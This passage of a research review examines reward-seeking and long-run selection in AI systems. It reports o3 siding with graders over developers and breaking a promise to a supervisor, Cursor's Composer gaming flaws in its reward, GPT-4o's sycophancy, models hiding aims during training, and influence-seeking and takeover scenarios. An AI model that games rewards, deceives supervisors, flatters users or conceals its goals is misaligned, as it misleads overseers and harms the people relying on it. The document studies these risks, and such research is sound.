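More contact between episodes could also teach a model to hide the broader aim. To do so, it would have to pass up easy chances to help its other copies and know which behaviour the training updates would change. According to the analysis, models in the near future probably won't do this well. Becoming an on-episode seeker may take a smaller change, since the model only has to narrow its idea of itself. But after training, something as small as notes that copies leave for one another could reverse that change.

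The analysis ends with tentative credences for models deployed in the near future:

| Kind of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| Wants reward in the current episode only | 55% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and hides this in training | 25% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and doesn't hide it | 20% |

These figures give the split among reward-seekers, not the probability that a model is one. The split is close enough to even that a few experiments on how models think of themselves could reverse it.

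A model that seeks reward only in the current episode may still pursue it over a long period. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, and these actions may span many conversations. A model that believes its whole deployment is one episode could have months to pursue that reward.

### What o3 did when graders and developers disagreed

The best direct evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens reward-seeking is the o3 experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested four versions of the model, none of which had safety training. To change what a version believed, they trained copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build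 a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model favors what it believes graders reward over what it believes users prefer.

The documents described only what people and graders prefer, so the copies had no examples of a model's behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt, which a capable model might recognize as a test. They gave two parties opposing preferences because a model that learns only one party's preference may assume the others share it.

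They repeated this for three choices of coding style and every pairing of graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the graders against each of the other three. Results for pairings without the graders changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase in siding with the graders was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

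Another experiment tested honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needed an editing tool, but it first had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. Some copies believed that graders reward finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while others believed the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Graders reward finishing the task | Graders reward honesty |
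|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that graders reward finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the main effect was to make it honest when it believed graders reward honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

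Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that had learned to cheat by editing the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in the graders' favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The method worked less well on a model they had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the graders on three of four tests. They attribute this to the model's weak training.

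The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Thoughts about graders may also matter less in a finished product. A comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the paper's forum version, cites tests from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that a model was thinking about a grader, the model mainly showed less of the style and presentation habits that graders reward. It didn't become markedly more misaligned.

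None of these results show how far ahead the models' aims extend, because a model that wants a good score on the current task would side with the graders just as a model scheming toward a long-term goal would. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from Apollo Research, says the results fit both explanations, though it considers current models more likely to want approval for its own sake. It suggests testing this by changing whether a model believes graders have power over its long-term goals.

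A similar experiment could test whether a reward-seeker cares about later episodes. Suppose a model can write a note that would help later copies score well, but writing it slightly lowers the current score. The experimenters could teach one copy that later copies will read the note and another that the company deletes all notes. They would also teach both that the developers don't want notes, so that a helpful model has no reason to write one.

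| What the model wants | Graders and developers disagree | The note will survive | The company deletes notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do what developers intend | Sides with developers | Doesn't write it | Doesn't write it |
| Reward in this episode | Sides with graders | Doesn't write it | Doesn't write it |
| Reward in all episodes | Sides with graders | Writes it, unless hiding its aim | Doesn't write it |

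Højmark and colleagues' experiments cover only the behaviour in the first column, where the two kinds of reward-seeker act alike. If the copies wrote more notes when they believed the notes would survive, they would be giving up present score for later score. Copies that wrote no notes might lack that aim or might be hiding it.

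## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots in public use

Researchers can randomly assign a deployed product's users to different versions and follow them for weeks or months, though they can't easily teach the product new beliefs or retrain it with a different reward. Such experiments are a good way to measure how a system changes its users, but they provide much less evidence about whether those changes then affect which version of the system stays in use.

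### How Google separated slow changes from immediate ones

In an A/B test, a company gives one random group of users version A of a product and another group version B, then compares the results. Most A/B tests are short, but Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured effects in Google's search ads that take months to appear. They wanted to know whether people become less willing to click on ads after seeing poor ones (ads blindness) or more willing after seeing good ones (ads sightedness).

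Running an ordinary test for longer doesn't isolate the change in users' habits. Suppose group B sees more ads than group A for three months. At the end, B's clicks differ from A's both because B's pages contain more ads and because B's users have changed their habits. The direct effect of the extra ads is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Even a small variation can hide the effect of changed habits, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

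They used two experimental designs instead. In the first, they showed both groups identical pages after the three months. Any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what the groups had seen earlier. This design works well, but it gives a result only at the end.

The second design takes a measurement every day. One fixed group of users sees version B throughout. Each day, a newly drawn group also sees version B for that day only, having almost always seen version A before. Both groups see the same version on the same day, so only their past experience differs. Suppose that on day 60 the new group clicks on 5% of ads and the fixed group on 4.5%. Then the fixed group's users have become a tenth less likely to click, and neither the season nor a recent update can explain the gap.

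Hohnhold and colleagues plotted these gaps for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, and exponential curves with a single learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Short tests miss most of a change that follows such a curve. If users covered half the remaining distance to the new level every month, a one-week test would capture about 15% of the eventual change and a three-month test 88%. The much larger immediate effect would also make that 15% hard to see.

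Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove the change. Quality here means both how relevant the ad was and how good the linked page was. They used this finding to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. They had few cases to fit the model to, because each was a study of about three months, and they found the effects of changes to page design much harder to predict than those of changes to the ads.

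The method follows only people who keep the same browser cookie for months, who may be unusual. The team argued that such a bias wouldn't explain why ad quality predicts the direction of the change. That is a fair argument for ads, but it wouldn't necessarily apply to a product without that pattern.

*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) applied Google's second design to ads in LinkedIn's feed. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps a holdout group that receives none of the changes, so it can measure their combined effect over a long period. A holdout can reveal the effect of many small changes that each looked harmless, but it can't separate users' new habits from the immediate effect of the product they are using.

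### A change in users is not selection for that change

An ads system can slowly cause ads blindness, in which users ignore ads, and this costs the system's owner money. Short tests could favour showing more ads because more ads brought in more clicks that week, and the blindness followed as a side effect. It therefore doesn't suggest that Google's ads system was selected for making people ignore ads.

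The same reasoning applies when the slow change happens to benefit the company. If showing more ads had gradually made people fonder of ads, a one-week test would have missed that too, so the change would have played no part in the decision. To show selection, researchers must also show that the change in users affected which version the company kept.

Google's engineers created that link on purpose in 2011, when they changed the formula that ranks ads to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. They also cut the number of ads on Google's mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

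This counts as long-run pressure under the three tests. Google gave up immediate clicks, and the choice depended on the interval, since short tests could favour more ads while long ones favoured fewer. Nobody ran a clean version of the path-cutting test, but the company's earlier reliance on short tests is a rough substitute. The case shows that an outer loop with a delay of three months or more can work in a large commercial product, but it doesn't show that long-run pressure can arise without an explicit long-run objective, because Google had one.

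Google's ranking formula uses ad quality to predict what users will do months later, so everyday ranking decisions rely on a forecast. Actual three-month outcomes affect the formula only when engineers use them to build or correct the predictive model. If engineers stopped running long studies, the model's stated time horizon would not change, but new long-run results would no longer influence the formula through the model.

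The company with the weekly chatbot could use Google's second design to test whether the offer to continue a conversation brings people back. One group would get the offer for three months, and a new group would get it each day. A difference between them would show that repeated offers change users' habits, but not that the Sunday updates favour the offer for this reason.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

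A recommender can also change in response to an experiment on its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. It stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

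The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group that received the reminders, and total use was 2.18% higher. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It had shown those people few such videos, so it had little evidence to correct the mistake. The reminders provided some of that evidence, and after the campaign the recommender gave more weight to related content. Models trained by reinforcement learning have a similar problem when they seldom try a good action.

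The effect is surprisingly large. Only 18.5% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the campaign affected only the additional 16% or so, each of them must have added late-night viewing equal to about 90% of the average user's. These people were probably heavy night-time users already, so their own viewing may have grown by a smaller percentage. That is still a large response to a video of under 30 seconds in a feed that typically shows about 400 videos a day.

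Randomization makes it very likely that the campaign caused the increase. The explanation is less certain, because the experiment randomized the reminders but not the recommender's later updates. Some viewers may have become interested in the celebrities and looked for more of their videos. Luo and colleagues found evidence that feeds shifted toward related categories, which supports their account, but new interest among viewers would also shift feeds that way. The platform could have separated the two explanations by stopping the recommender from learning from the reminders for half the people who received them.

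Even if their account is right, the recommender learned to show videos that people wanted to watch at that moment. It did not sacrifice any of its immediate score, and nothing in the results suggests that it favoured celebrity videos because of what viewers would do weeks later. The increase lasted because the system kept using what it had learned, much as early errors persist in Hardt's retraining formula.

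The result also suggests caution when testing a live system for long-run pressure, because users' responses to the test can become training data.

### Seven weeks with X's feed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report the most informative recent experiment on a political feed. They didn't need X's cooperation because, in 2023, the platform let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

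The effect depended on which feed people had used before. The table shows the difference in percentage points between those who switched and those who stayed:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
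| Didn't have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the differences in the first column are statistically significant. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other side.

To find out what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. This gave them about 268,500 posts from each type of feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Political activists wrote 27% of the algorithmic posts and 22% of the chronological ones, while news organizations wrote 11% and 27%, respectively. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts made up 33% and 32%.

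People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists. Those accounts also appear in a person's chronological feed, which may explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little. In a smaller sample, conservative accounts made up a 60% larger share of the chronological feed among people who had used the algorithm for the seven weeks than among those who hadn't. This is auto-induced distributional shift in a real product, because what the algorithm showed people in July changed which accounts could appear in their feeds in September.

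The groups in the two columns may also differ in ways that affect the results. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which users had to actively choose. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other measured traits, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.

If their explanation is right, studies that only switch an algorithm off will underestimate its effects. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election switched the algorithm off and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The path-cutting test has the same weakness when the cut comes late, because both users and models can retain behavior they learned before it.

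The experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm was selected for changing political views. Posts by activists may rank highly because they get likes and replies straight away, or because the company's engineers chose weights that favour them. Neither explanation requires anyone to measure what readers believe or whom they follow seven weeks later. The algorithm did increase engagement over the seven weeks, so a company that compared ranking formulas over that period might well keep this one. The company would then be selecting for engagement, and the political change would come along with it, like a hitchhiking trait in training.

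### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a harmful chatbot update is OpenAI's release of a new version of GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short explanation within days, followed by a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

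OpenAI first trains such an update on examples of good replies, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines, and whether users like it. The April update added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, made changes to the model's memory of past conversations, and used more recent data.

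Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreement. The ratings alone may therefore not have been enough to cause the problem. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

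Four kinds of check failed to stop the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations before release | Generally good, but none measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |

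Despite the experts' unease, OpenAI went with the good test results and released the update. Over the next two days, early usage and feedback made the problem clear. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when A/B tests look good, and planned an early testing phase that users could opt into.

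Short-term optimization explains this case well. People liked agreeable replies when they read them, so the model could become more agreeable without giving up immediate approval for a later benefit. The thumbs signal was also new in this update, so its long-run effects on users can't have shaped the model that OpenAI released in April. The A/B test included usage patterns, so it could have favoured a version that brought people back, but only if they returned before the test ended. OpenAI doesn't say how long the test ran.

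The release also shows how two loops can favour different outcomes. Training and the A/B test favoured the agreeable version, but the company removed it a few days later after reviewing the public release. The review worked because the change was large enough for people to notice. A version that became slightly more agreeable with each of the next ten updates might not have caused the same alarm.

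In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would lengthen the stated horizon. The change should help if people tire of flattery or come to regret the advice, but it could make the problem worse if flattery helps keep them coming back.

### People return to a chatbot that agrees with them

The evidence so far points toward the second possibility, though it covers only people's intentions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

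For their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash between March and August 2025, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of chatbots. The findings on how a chatbot's agreement affects people are less likely to be out of date.

Cheng and colleagues measured that effect by having 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

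People who talked to the agreeable version felt about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right. They were 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. They still rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

Two further experiments, with 1,605 people in total, used written scenarios and found larger effects on judgment. In messages to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable advice. A warmer tone made no significant difference to people's judgments. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

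An important weakness of the comparison, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. The critical chatbot was told to disapprove, so some of the gap may come from people becoming more apologetic after criticism, and some of the preference may be a dislike of being scolded. A chatbot that asked what the other person might be feeling, without passing judgment, could be both popular and helpful. However, the researchers found neutral replies hard to produce because people often took them as approval.

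In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the experiment is good evidence of an incentive for sycophancy. It doesn't show that training leads models to pursue that incentive, because the sycophancy came from the experimenters' instructions. Cheng and colleagues argue that optimizing for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. The GPT-4o update and Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users support that view.

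The results also make the first of the three tests hard to apply. Agreement raises both the immediate rating and the stated intention to return, so a system under either short-run or long-run pressure would become more agreeable. People who say they intend to return also may not do so. Ratings taken right after one conversation can't show whether people still trust the chatbot after they lose a friend because they didn't apologize.

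### Training on what programmers do next

OpenAI released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year. Cursor releases updates much more often and is the closest public example of a chatbot updated weekly.

Its autocomplete model, Tab, suggests the next change as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

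0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training of this kind produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to ignore fewer bad ones. The short-term reward improved the product, at least by this measure.

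Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on larger jobs, such as editing several files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how in each round Cursor collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs automated tests before releasing it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

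Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in the reward:

- Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it lost nothing for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits began to fall sharply, until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

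Both exploits avoid a penalty on the current task, and Cursor dealt with both by changing the immediate reward. This is what one would expect from short-term optimization. A habit that depended on what customers did weeks later should have been harder to remove this way.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users who are trying to get work done will object. This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation, since a programmer notices a missing edit, while someone who receives flattering advice may be pleased with it. Even with code, Cursor found the decline in edits through monitoring, and a slower decline might have taken longer to spot.

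### How far ahead the coding loop reaches

Neither account from Cursor gives an optimization horizon, but one can estimate it by following each path from an action to a later version of the model:

| Path | Longest likely delay |
|---|---|
| A programmer accepts or ignores a Tab suggestion | Seconds |
| A user responds to an edit by Composer | About an hour for most tasks |
| Cursor compares versions by whether their edits stay in the codebase | The length of the comparison, perhaps days or weeks |
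| Earlier suggestions change the code and habits that later training data reflect | No fixed limit |

The first estimate fits a similar system from another developer. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion tool that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't accept a suggestion within ten seconds. If a programmer accepts a suggestion and it causes a crash the next day, the tool still counts the suggestion as a success.

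The training method also keeps the direct horizon short. The policy gradient calculation that Cursor uses for Tab needs data from the version it is updating, so Cursor tries to release each version quickly and train on fresh responses. Jain says each cycle for Tab takes one and a half to two hours. At five hours a cycle, Composer could go through up to 430 updates in three months. A complaint that arrived after three months would concern a version hundreds of updates old and would be of little use in this kind of training.

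The comparison between versions could select for longer-term effects, because whether an edit stays in the codebase depends on what happens after the user first sees it. Cursor doesn't say how long an edit must stay to count. If the period is a day, a version isn't penalised for code that breaks after a week. If it is a month, selection could favour code that is easier to maintain, but also code that people find too tangled to remove.

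The last path has no fixed limit because accepted code becomes part of the context for later suggestions. If Tab's suggestions lead a team to adopt a certain style, the team may accept more suggestions in that style next month. The updates would then favour that style more strongly, as with the chatbot's offer, though the calculation would not credit the original suggestions with changing the team.

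Cursor's published results show no sign that training pushes its models toward outcomes more than days or weeks away, but they couldn't easily reveal such a push. The company hasn't reported a test that removes the influence of earlier versions on its users, for example by training on responses from programmers who had been using a frozen model. It also hasn't reported whether comparing versions over a month would favour different habits from comparing them over a day.

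## Selection among models, companies and institutions

Cursor chooses between versions of its own models, but its customers can switch to another company's product. Products that keep their customers bring in money for the next model, and rivals copy what seems to have worked. A behavior that helps a product survive for two years could spread this way even if training only ever scored single replies. There are four well-known arguments that selection on this scale could lead to results that nobody chose.

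### Goals that are easy to measure

Trial and error works well when results can be measured quickly. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) points out that someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, with police forces reducing reported crime instead of actual crime and companies increasingly profiting by manipulating customers.

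Most of this is short-term optimization repeated many times, with long-run harm as a side effect. The delay could grow when people try to repair the measures. At first, they notice that a measure has gone wrong and replace it. Christiano expects this work to eventually become too complex for human reasoning, so that it also depends on trial and error, possibly over longer timescales.

The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence and, like Carlsmith's schemers, do well in training to get it. Christiano also has in mind corrupt officials and companies obsessed with growth. Influence gained now helps such a system gain more later, so there is no fixed limit on how long the benefit can be delayed.

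Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. As with schemers, they might be common because so many aims are possible. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn roughly the right behaviour before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

### Competition that carries on whoever takes part

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) introduces processes that continue regardless of who carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will usually get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

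Critch's main example is a story about companies that buy software to automate their management. Those that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Competitive pressure to produce leads to the same result each time, much as an optimizing system in Flint's sense returns to its target after a disturbance.

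These stories illustrate a mechanism but do not show that it operates. Readers objected that if each company's AI did what the owners wanted, the company could compete hard and still spend the proceeds on people. The reply was that owners may fail to reach an agreement. For example, a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down, even while wishing every other board would keep theirs. On this view, the outcome depends both on how well each AI follows instructions and on whether competitors can make and enforce agreements.

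### Agents that spread

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies three standard conditions for natural selection to AI agents: they vary, each generation resembles the one before, and some variants spread faster than others. A new model can resemble an old one even if developers train it from scratch, because they usually reuse earlier designs, data and training environments. Web browsers have changed in a similar way. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster browsers that worked with more websites, and Microsoft built its successor, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

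An agent spreads if people adopt it. Being useful helps, but so does appearing useful or being difficult to switch off. If two agents work equally well, a company will find it easier to drop the one its daily operations don't depend on. Hendrycks also expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one with the rule "never break the law", because the first has more options.

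Hendrycks calls these traits selfish, by which he means any behaviour that spreads an agent's information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that puts someone out of work by doing the job cheaply can count as selfish. Evidence that AI is becoming more selfish in this sense therefore wouldn't show that it wants power.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do. If AI takes over these roles, even without seeking power, an institution could neglect people and still thrive, and one that kept people involved might lose to competitors that didn't.

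Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue as a present-day parallel, since these states depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them. The pressures they describe can act very slowly. In their account, the need for public education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

| Argument | What varies | What others copy | What decides survival | Delay |
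|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Strategies and AI systems | Whatever raises a measured score | The score, and later the influence already gained | Short at first, then no fixed limit |
| Critch | How far companies automate | Software and business practices | Speed and cost of production | Months to years |
| Hendrycks | The designs and goals of AI agents | Weights, designs, data and behaviour | Adoption by users and companies | One model generation, which could shrink to minutes |
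| Kulveit and colleagues | Companies, governments and cultural practices | Ways of working that need fewer people | Success against competitors | Years to generations |

### How strong is selection between releases?

Suppose the chatbot company prepares 16 candidate models for each release and keeps the best one. Each choice provides at most 4 bits of selection, since 2⁴ is 16, so ten releases provide at most 40 bits. If eight companies did this and all built their next models on the single best result, they would together be choosing one model from 128, which provides at most 7 bits per round, or 70 over ten rounds.

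Gradient descent can draw on far more information than selection among models, companies or institutions. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, so 100,000 ratings in one weekly update could carry up to 100,000 bits, although much of that would be noise. Carlsmith expects researchers' trial and error, and the spread of models that are good at getting themselves copied, to be weak enough compared with gradient descent to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming. That judgement is about the motives a model acquires in training, so it doesn't settle what happens to a whole industry.

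The 4 bits also limit the company's total selection across all traits, so any one trait gets only a share. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 will score about 1.77 standard deviations above the average. If an unintended trait has a correlation of 0.1 with the score, choosing the best candidate raises the trait by about 0.18 standard deviations. If each new set of candidates varies just as much around the previous winner, ten releases raise the trait by about 1.8 standard deviations on average.

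The trait also changes by chance. In this example, the change over ten releases has a standard deviation of about 3.1, so random drift could easily hide or reverse the trend in any one company.

Hendrycks expects AI systems to go through generations much faster than this, with perhaps hundreds or thousands of modifications an hour. At 100 generations an hour and one bit per generation, 40 bits would take 24 minutes. But a developer who waits three months for each result gets only four rounds a year, which yields at most 16 bits if each round compares 16 candidates. Faster generations therefore strengthen selection for effects that appear quickly, but do little for selection on slow effects unless developers test many more candidates in parallel.

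### When weak selection still matters

If training doesn't affect the trait in this example, the gain grows with each release. But if training removes half of the accumulated gain before every release, the average levels off at about 0.35 standard deviations. Weak selection is therefore most likely to matter for traits that training neither rewards nor penalizes. For instance, an assistant might store a customer's notes in a form that other products can't read. Nobody would notice this when rating a reply, but it could affect which product the customer is still using two years later.

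Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of an opposing pressure on a much larger scale. A government that ruined its taxpayers used to lose revenue, and this loss could outweigh whatever it gained by ignoring them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, even a small advantage from ignoring citizens might be enough to change how governments behave. Counting bits is therefore a poor objection to their argument. A better objection would be that AI won't replace most human work, or that people will keep their influence through votes and ownership even if it does.

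The limit of 4 bits per release also applies only to choosing between finished candidates. Managers can read about a rival's success and copy the approach on purpose, which transfers far more information than market selection between products. Critch's story mostly depends on this kind of imitation. Imitation can spread a practice through an industry within months, but the people copying the practice understand at least part of it.

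### Breeding or natural selection?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think AI development is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection in the wild. People breed dogs for obedience, and the competition between dogs to become parents doesn't make them want to dominate their owners. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Hendrycks's three conditions, but regard these as minimum conditions that very different processes can meet.

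AI development differs from standard cases of biological evolution. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and they often redesign a system in one large step. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, which mixes their lines of descent and weakens natural selection. Boudry and Friederich conclude that even ruthless competition between companies needn't produce selfish AI, because buyers may want docile products.

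Hendrycks anticipates the comparison with breeding and replies that competition largely determines what the breeders choose. A developer who prefers a safer model may still have to release the more profitable one, or lose customers to someone who does. Hendrycks adds that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must argue either that it won't occur or that it will be weak. To argue that it will be weak, they must show that adaptation will be slow and that there won't be many different agents or much competition.

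This reply is convincing about who sets the criteria, but it doesn't establish what they favour. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) starts from the same idea, that AI is under selection for usefulness, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that this selection makes AI submissive or sycophantic. The resulting danger, it argues, is that chatbots will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

Both sides expect sycophancy, so finding it doesn't show which is right. Hendrycks expects it because an agent that tells users what they want to hear appears useful. A better test would be a trait that helps a product survive without pleasing anyone, such as making itself hard to replace. Such traits should disappear as customers learn about them if buyers' wishes control the process, but persist despite complaints if helping the product survive is enough to preserve them.

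The two sides agree about what would happen if people lost control of how AI systems are bred. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision and compete to survive. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things.

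Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction in their 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. They see intelligent redesign as a reason for more concern. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could pass on improvements they had acquired or designed, without waiting for useful random mutations. Boudry and Friederich, however, think redesign makes the process less like natural selection. Both points can be true. Deliberate design speeds up change, and whether the change is dangerous depends on who designs it and what they want.

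Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep complete, centralized control over AI reproduction. This would rule out an ecosystem scenario, but it wouldn't remove the commercial pressure that Hendrycks describes, because the people who choose which systems to reproduce also compete with each other.

### Can developers reverse a trend?

Unlike natural selection, a developer can stop when the process starts to produce something harmful, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. The example with 16 candidates gives a rough idea of how much a developer gives up by intervening. Suppose the company measures the unwanted trait, discards the eight candidates that have the most of it, and keeps the best of the rest.

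Discarding those eight lowers the trait by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, more than four times what selection adds in an ordinary release. The company would therefore need to do this in only about one release out of every four or five to offset the effect of selection. The best of the eight remaining candidates scores about 1.42 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.77 for the best of all sixteen, so the company loses about a fifth of that release's improvement. Over five releases, it loses about 4% of the total improvement.

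A developer can remove a trait that barely helps the product without losing much, provided it can measure the trait. If the trait is closely tied to success, discarding the candidate models that have it usually means discarding the best one, and a rival that keeps the trait gains an advantage with each release. A developer may also not want to remove a trait that keeps customers paying.

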